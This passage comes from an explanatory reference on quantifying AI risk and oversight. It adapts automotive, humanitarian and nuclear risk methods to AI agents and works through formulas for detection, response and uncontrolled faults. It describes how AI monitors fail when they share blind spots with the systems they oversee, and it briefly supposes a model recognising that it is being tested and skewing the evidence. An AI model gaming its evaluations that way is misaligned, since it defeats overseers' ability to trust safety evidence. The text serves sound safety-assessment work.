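They combine this class with the severity of the harm and with exposure, which is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. The result determines how strict the engineering must be, from level A to level D. For a potentially fatal fault in an everyday driving situation, the standard requires level B if the fault is in class C1 and level D if it is in C3. The requirements get stricter when people are less able to cope, even if the fault is no more common. The AI version of the Torino scale has no term for people's ability to cope.

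An AI company could classify its agents in the same way, by the share of drills in which staff stop them in time. It would need about 300 consecutive successful drills to show that an agent belongs in C1. It would also have to repeat the drills for each new model, whereas drivers' reactions to a given brake fault stay much the same from year to year.

Disaster planners use a broader measure. The INFORM Risk Index, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre maintains, compares countries' risk of humanitarian crises. It combines three scores from 0 to 10, for hazard and exposure ($H$), vulnerability ($V$) and lack of coping capacity ($L$):

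$$\text{Risk} = \sqrt[3]{H \times V \times L}$$

Coping capacity includes the quality of government as well as roads, communications and health care. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* explains that such factors are included because inadequate governance can hamper the response to a disaster and so increase the damage, even though it does not cause the disaster. The equivalent for AI might include on-call staff, spare equipment and tested fallbacks. It is easier to count these resources than to measure how well an organisation responds. In June 2026, OpenAI had on-call staff and full authority over its agents but let the test continue.

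### Why multiplying scores misleads

A score of 8 means more than a score of 4, but not twice as much. In one common table from the car industry, an occurrence score of 4 means that one item in 10,000 has a fault, and a score of 8 means that one in 50 does, which is 200 times as frequent.

Multiplying scores for severity, frequency and detection can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose two faults both have a severity score of 8. The first occurs in one item in 50 (score 8), and checks miss 5% of cases (score 2). The second occurs in one item in 10,000 (score 4), and checks miss half of the cases (score 5). The second fault ranks higher, with a product of 160 against 128, even though the first gets past the checks 20 times as often. The detection scores given to these percentages are invented for this example.

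| | Common fault | Rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| Risk priority number | 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 | 8 × 4 × 5 = 160 |
| Items with an undetected fault | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The rare fault gets the higher number, although the common one goes undetected 20 times as often. Partly because of such problems, the car industry's 2019 handbook replaced the multiplication with a table that gives priority to severe faults.

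The INFORM index has a similar weakness if people read it as a measure of expected harm. When the score for lack of coping capacity doubles, the index rises by only 26%, regardless of how much the actual damage changes. The index is meant for comparing countries, where this matters less.

ISO 26262 mostly avoids the problem because its table gives the same results as adding the class numbers, which is reasonable when each step represents roughly the same ratio. A driver's chance of failing is at most 1% in class C1 and at most 10% in C2, so that step is about a factor of ten.

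Sienicki and Sienicki point out that multiplication also makes every factor necessary, because a single zero makes the product zero. If an assessor multiplied capability by autonomy, a model that only answers questions would get a risk score of zero, even though a criminal could use its answers to do harm. Probabilities are safer to multiply, since 40% really is twice 20%, but only if the assessor accounts for how each one depends on the others.

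### The gap between capability and control

Sienicki and Sienicki subtract instead of multiplying. Their capability-control gap, $G = C_{\text{AI}} - C_{\text{control}}$, is the difference between AI's capabilities and society's capacity to control them. These two quantities have no common unit, so whether the gap grows or shrinks can depend on how each is scaled. For example, if an index of AI capability rises from 60 to 80 while an index of control rises from 50 to 65, the gap grows from 10 to 15. If the control index had been designed with every value 50% higher, it would have risen from 75 to 97.5, and the gap would have fallen from −15 to −17.5, making the same events look like progress. Putting both indices on a scale from 0 to 1 does not help, because that scale is just as arbitrary.

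A single gap figure can also hide a weak point. If a company greatly improved its filters against questions about weapons but remained unable to stop its agents, its average control score would still rise. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend separate requirements for each kind of failure. Assessors can use a common unit for many of these, comparing the number of serious decisions that agents make per hour with the number that reviewers can check properly.

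Time is another common unit. The comparison is between $\tau_{\text{AI}}$, the typical time between consequential changes to the systems in use, and $\tau_{\text{response}}$, the time people need to assess a change and adapt their safeguards. People fall behind if

$$\tau_{\text{AI}} < \tau_{\text{response}}$$

Suppose a company gives its agents a new model or new tools every four weeks, and its safety team needs ten weeks to assess each change. In a year the company makes 13 changes and the team assesses about five, so the agents run with about eight changes that nobody has fully assessed. Three teams could assess every change, but each change would still be in use for ten weeks before its assessment was complete.

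The company may still be safe. Existing restrictions may already cover a change, and the company can also hold the change back until the assessment is ready. Holding it back closes the gap completely but slows progress.

### A worked example

Suppose a company's agents produce $\lambda$ dangerous faults a year. The company detects each fault with probability $d$, and responds in time to a detected fault with probability $r$. It stops a fault only if it does both, so the number of uncontrolled faults a year is

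$$U = \lambda(1 - dr)$$

All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Strong oversight | Weak oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous faults a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of detection | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of a timely response after detection | 80% | 40% |
| Share of faults that the company stops | 72% | 20% |
| Uncontrolled faults a year | 0.028 | 0.08 |
| Average time between uncontrolled faults | 36 years | 12.5 years |
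| Chance of at least one in ten years | 24% | 55% |

The system is equally faulty in both columns, but uncontrolled faults are almost three times as common in the second. An assessment of the model alone would not detect this increase.

Ord's method shows how much of this rate the company could remove. If it could achieve at most 95% for both detection and response, about 0.01 uncontrolled faults a year would remain. The shortfall in oversight therefore contributes about 0.018 faults a year in the first case and 0.07 in the second.

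The formula also helps a company decide what to improve first. With weak oversight, raising the detection rate by ten percentage points would prevent 0.004 uncontrolled faults a year, and raising the rate of timely response by the same amount would prevent 0.005. Improving either ability prevents more faults when the other is stronger, and even perfect detection prevents none if the company never responds in time. The weaker ability therefore usually deserves attention first.

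Nuclear regulators already set limits on such rates. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that US operators have to show that a reactor's core would be damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and that a large release of radioactivity would occur less than once in a million years. AI companies have defined their thresholds only loosely. The company in the example, with 0.1 dangerous faults a year, would have to stop 99.9% of them to match the limit for core damage, and it would need about 3,000 drills in a row without a failure to show that it could. The comparison is rough, because an AI fault may do much less or much more harm than a damaged reactor. But it suggests that companies can't bring AI to nuclear standards through better oversight alone, and would also have to make dangerous faults rarer or limit what a fault can damage.

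### From a fault to a permanent loss

Most uncontrolled faults would not be catastrophes, and people might recover from one that was. Sienicki and Sienicki calculate the probability of a permanent existential loss as

$$p = p_{\text{cat}}(1 - Q) + p_{\text{other}}$$

where $p_{\text{cat}}$ is the probability of a catastrophe and $Q$ the chance of avoiding permanent loss if one happens. The last term, $p_{\text{other}}$, covers permanent losses without any such catastrophe, for example if people gradually hand over so many decisions that they can never regain their influence. A calculation based on faults misses this term altogether, because every system may work as its owner intended.

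Assessors should not judge a safeguard by $Q$ alone. For example, a 10% chance of catastrophe might consist of an 8% chance of one that people would recover from and a 2% chance of a permanent one. If a new safeguard cuts these to 2% and 1%, it halves the risk of permanent catastrophe, but $Q$ falls from 80% to 67% because the safeguard reduced the recoverable risk by a larger proportion.

### When the overseer shares the system's blind spot

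The worked example applies the same 90% chance of detection to every fault. This is wrong if the system's mistakes and its overseer's mistakes have a common cause. AI judges often accept wrong answers that they would also have given, so an AI overseer may miss the kinds of faults that the system makes.

Suppose an AI overseer detects the faults, and 20% of dangerous faults come from a blind spot it shares with the system it oversees. It catches none of these and 90% of the rest, or 72% in total. The number of uncontrolled faults rises from 0.028 to 0.042 a year. The company may never notice, because its staff can plant only faults they have thought of, and the overseer may well catch 90% of those.

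More overseers with the same blind spot hardly help:

| AI overseers | Uncontrolled faults a year if overseers miss faults independently | If all share the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.037 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.036 |
| Any number | at least 0.020 | at least 0.036 |

If the overseers are independent, adding enough of them leaves only the 20% of cases in which the response comes too late. The rate cannot fall below 0.036, however many overseers there are, if they all share a blind spot. Adding one different overseer that caught only half of all faults, including half of those in the blind spot, would lower the rate more than adding a hundred copies of the original. With one original overseer and one of the new kind, detection would rise from 72% to 86%, and the rate would fall to about 0.031.

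A shared fault can also disable the response. If the software that shuts down agents relies on the same model as the monitor, both may fail at the same time. The assessor then cannot multiply $d$ by a value of $r$ measured under normal conditions.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish these shared failures from failures that spread from one part to another, as when an agent overloads a server and stops the monitor running on it. Using different overseers protects against a shared blind spot, but protecting the monitor from an overloaded server requires running it on separate equipment.

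### Counting the same thing twice

A more capable model can be both more dangerous and harder to oversee. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats a model's capabilities as the hazard, since people can use them for good or harm, but concedes that the line between hazards and other sources of risk is partly subjective. An assessor who raises the hazard because a model is more capable, and then lowers the chance of detection for the same reason, may appear to be counting capability twice.

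A risk calculation can include the loss of human capacity alongside the hazard as long as the two describe different things. The hazard should be the number of dangerous faults before anyone intervenes, and $d$ and $r$ should describe what happens to those faults afterwards. Rating a fault as more severe because nobody could stop it, and then also reducing $r$, counts the same loss twice.

Assessors can also count safeguards twice, which makes the result too low. Suppose a company estimates from past accidents that it has 0.028 faults a year. These are the faults that its oversight failed to stop. If the company multiplies by 0.28 to allow for oversight again, it gets 0.008, less than a third of the true rate.

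Another kind of double counting occurs when assessors add up contributions. Imagine that a new model doubles the number of dangerous faults to 0.2 a year and lowers the chance of detection from 90% to 60%, while the chance of a timely response stays at 80%:

| | Detection 90% | Detection 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 dangerous faults a year | 0.028 uncontrolled | 0.052 uncontrolled |
| 0.2 dangerous faults a year | 0.056 uncontrolled | 0.104 uncontrolled |

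The new model adds 0.076 uncontrolled faults a year. Restoring the old level of detection would remove 0.048 a year, and halving the number of faults would remove 0.052. These reductions sum to 0.100, more than the model added. Ord notes in the 80,000 Hours interview that risk factors overlap in this way, so eliminating one reduces the benefit of eliminating the next. An assessor can report each factor's contribution, but should calculate the total by changing all the factors at once.

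### Uncertainty about a system that nobody fully understands

Engineers can estimate how reliable a power grid is from the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that this does not work for modern AI, because nobody can divide a model into parts with known failure rates, and a model may fail in ways its developers never considered. The paper recommends estimating probabilities in broad bands, such as powers of ten, instead of precise figures, and writing down the evidence and assumptions behind each band.

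In the example, a company might estimate that it will have 0.03 to 0.3 dangerous faults a year, detect 50% to 95% of them, and respond in time to 40% to 90% of those it detects. The rate of uncontrolled faults would then be between 0.004 and 0.24 a year, or from once in about 230 years to once in four. Reporting this wide range is more honest than reporting only 0.028. Comparing the inputs also shows where to look for better evidence, since uncertainty about the number of faults changes the result by a factor of ten, and uncertainty about oversight changes it by a factor of between five and six.

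Bands don't solve a deeper problem, which is that a company can only count the faults it knows about. If its understanding of a system gets worse, it finds fewer faults, and its records improve. One partial remedy is to have two teams search the same work separately. If the first finds $n_1$ faults, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

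If two teams find 30 and 20 faults, with 15 in common, there are probably about 40 in total. The teams have found 35, so about five remain. But this estimate is reliable only if the teams search independently. If both rely on the same AI model, they will find many of the same faults and miss the same others, so the formula will underestimate the total. The more faults they both miss, the larger the error will be.

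A company should count only the oversight that it can demonstrate. If a model may have recognised that it was being tested, the company should calculate the risk with and without the test results and publish both figures. A large difference means that the safety claim depends on evidence the model could have influenced. The company should also stop using an estimate when the model, its tools or its access change substantially, because the old detection rate may no longer apply.

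### Matching protection to the capacity that remains

Even a rough assessment can help a company choose safeguards, because people who are too slow need different safeguards than people who cannot understand the work. The levels in the table below are this reference's own synthesis. No standard prescribes them, and nobody has tested them as a set. A company may have full capacity for one task and none for another, so it should assess each task separately.

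| Remaining human capacity | Typical evidence | Protective measures |
|---|---|---|
| People can judge the work and stop it in time | Reviewers catch nearly all planted faults without AI help, and drills succeed | Checks of samples, logs, regular drills, practice without AI |
| People can judge the work only with AI help, and can stop it in time | Catch rates are high with AI tools and low without them | Overseers with different blind spots, faults planted by outsiders, human approval of irreversible actions |
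| People cannot judge the work but can stop it in time | Drills succeed once an alarm sounds, but reviewers cannot tell good work from bad | Minimal access, formal proofs where possible, a rule to stop first and investigate later, tested fallbacks |
| People can judge the work but cannot stop it in time | Reviewers recognise faults only after the harm is done | Automatic stops, delays before irreversible actions, limits on speed and on the number of copies |
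| People can neither judge the work nor stop it in time | Planted faults go unnoticed and drills fail | Isolation, no irreversible actions, no wider access and no more capable model until capacity recovers |
| Unknown | Nobody has run valid tests, or the model may have recognised them | The same measures as when people can do neither |
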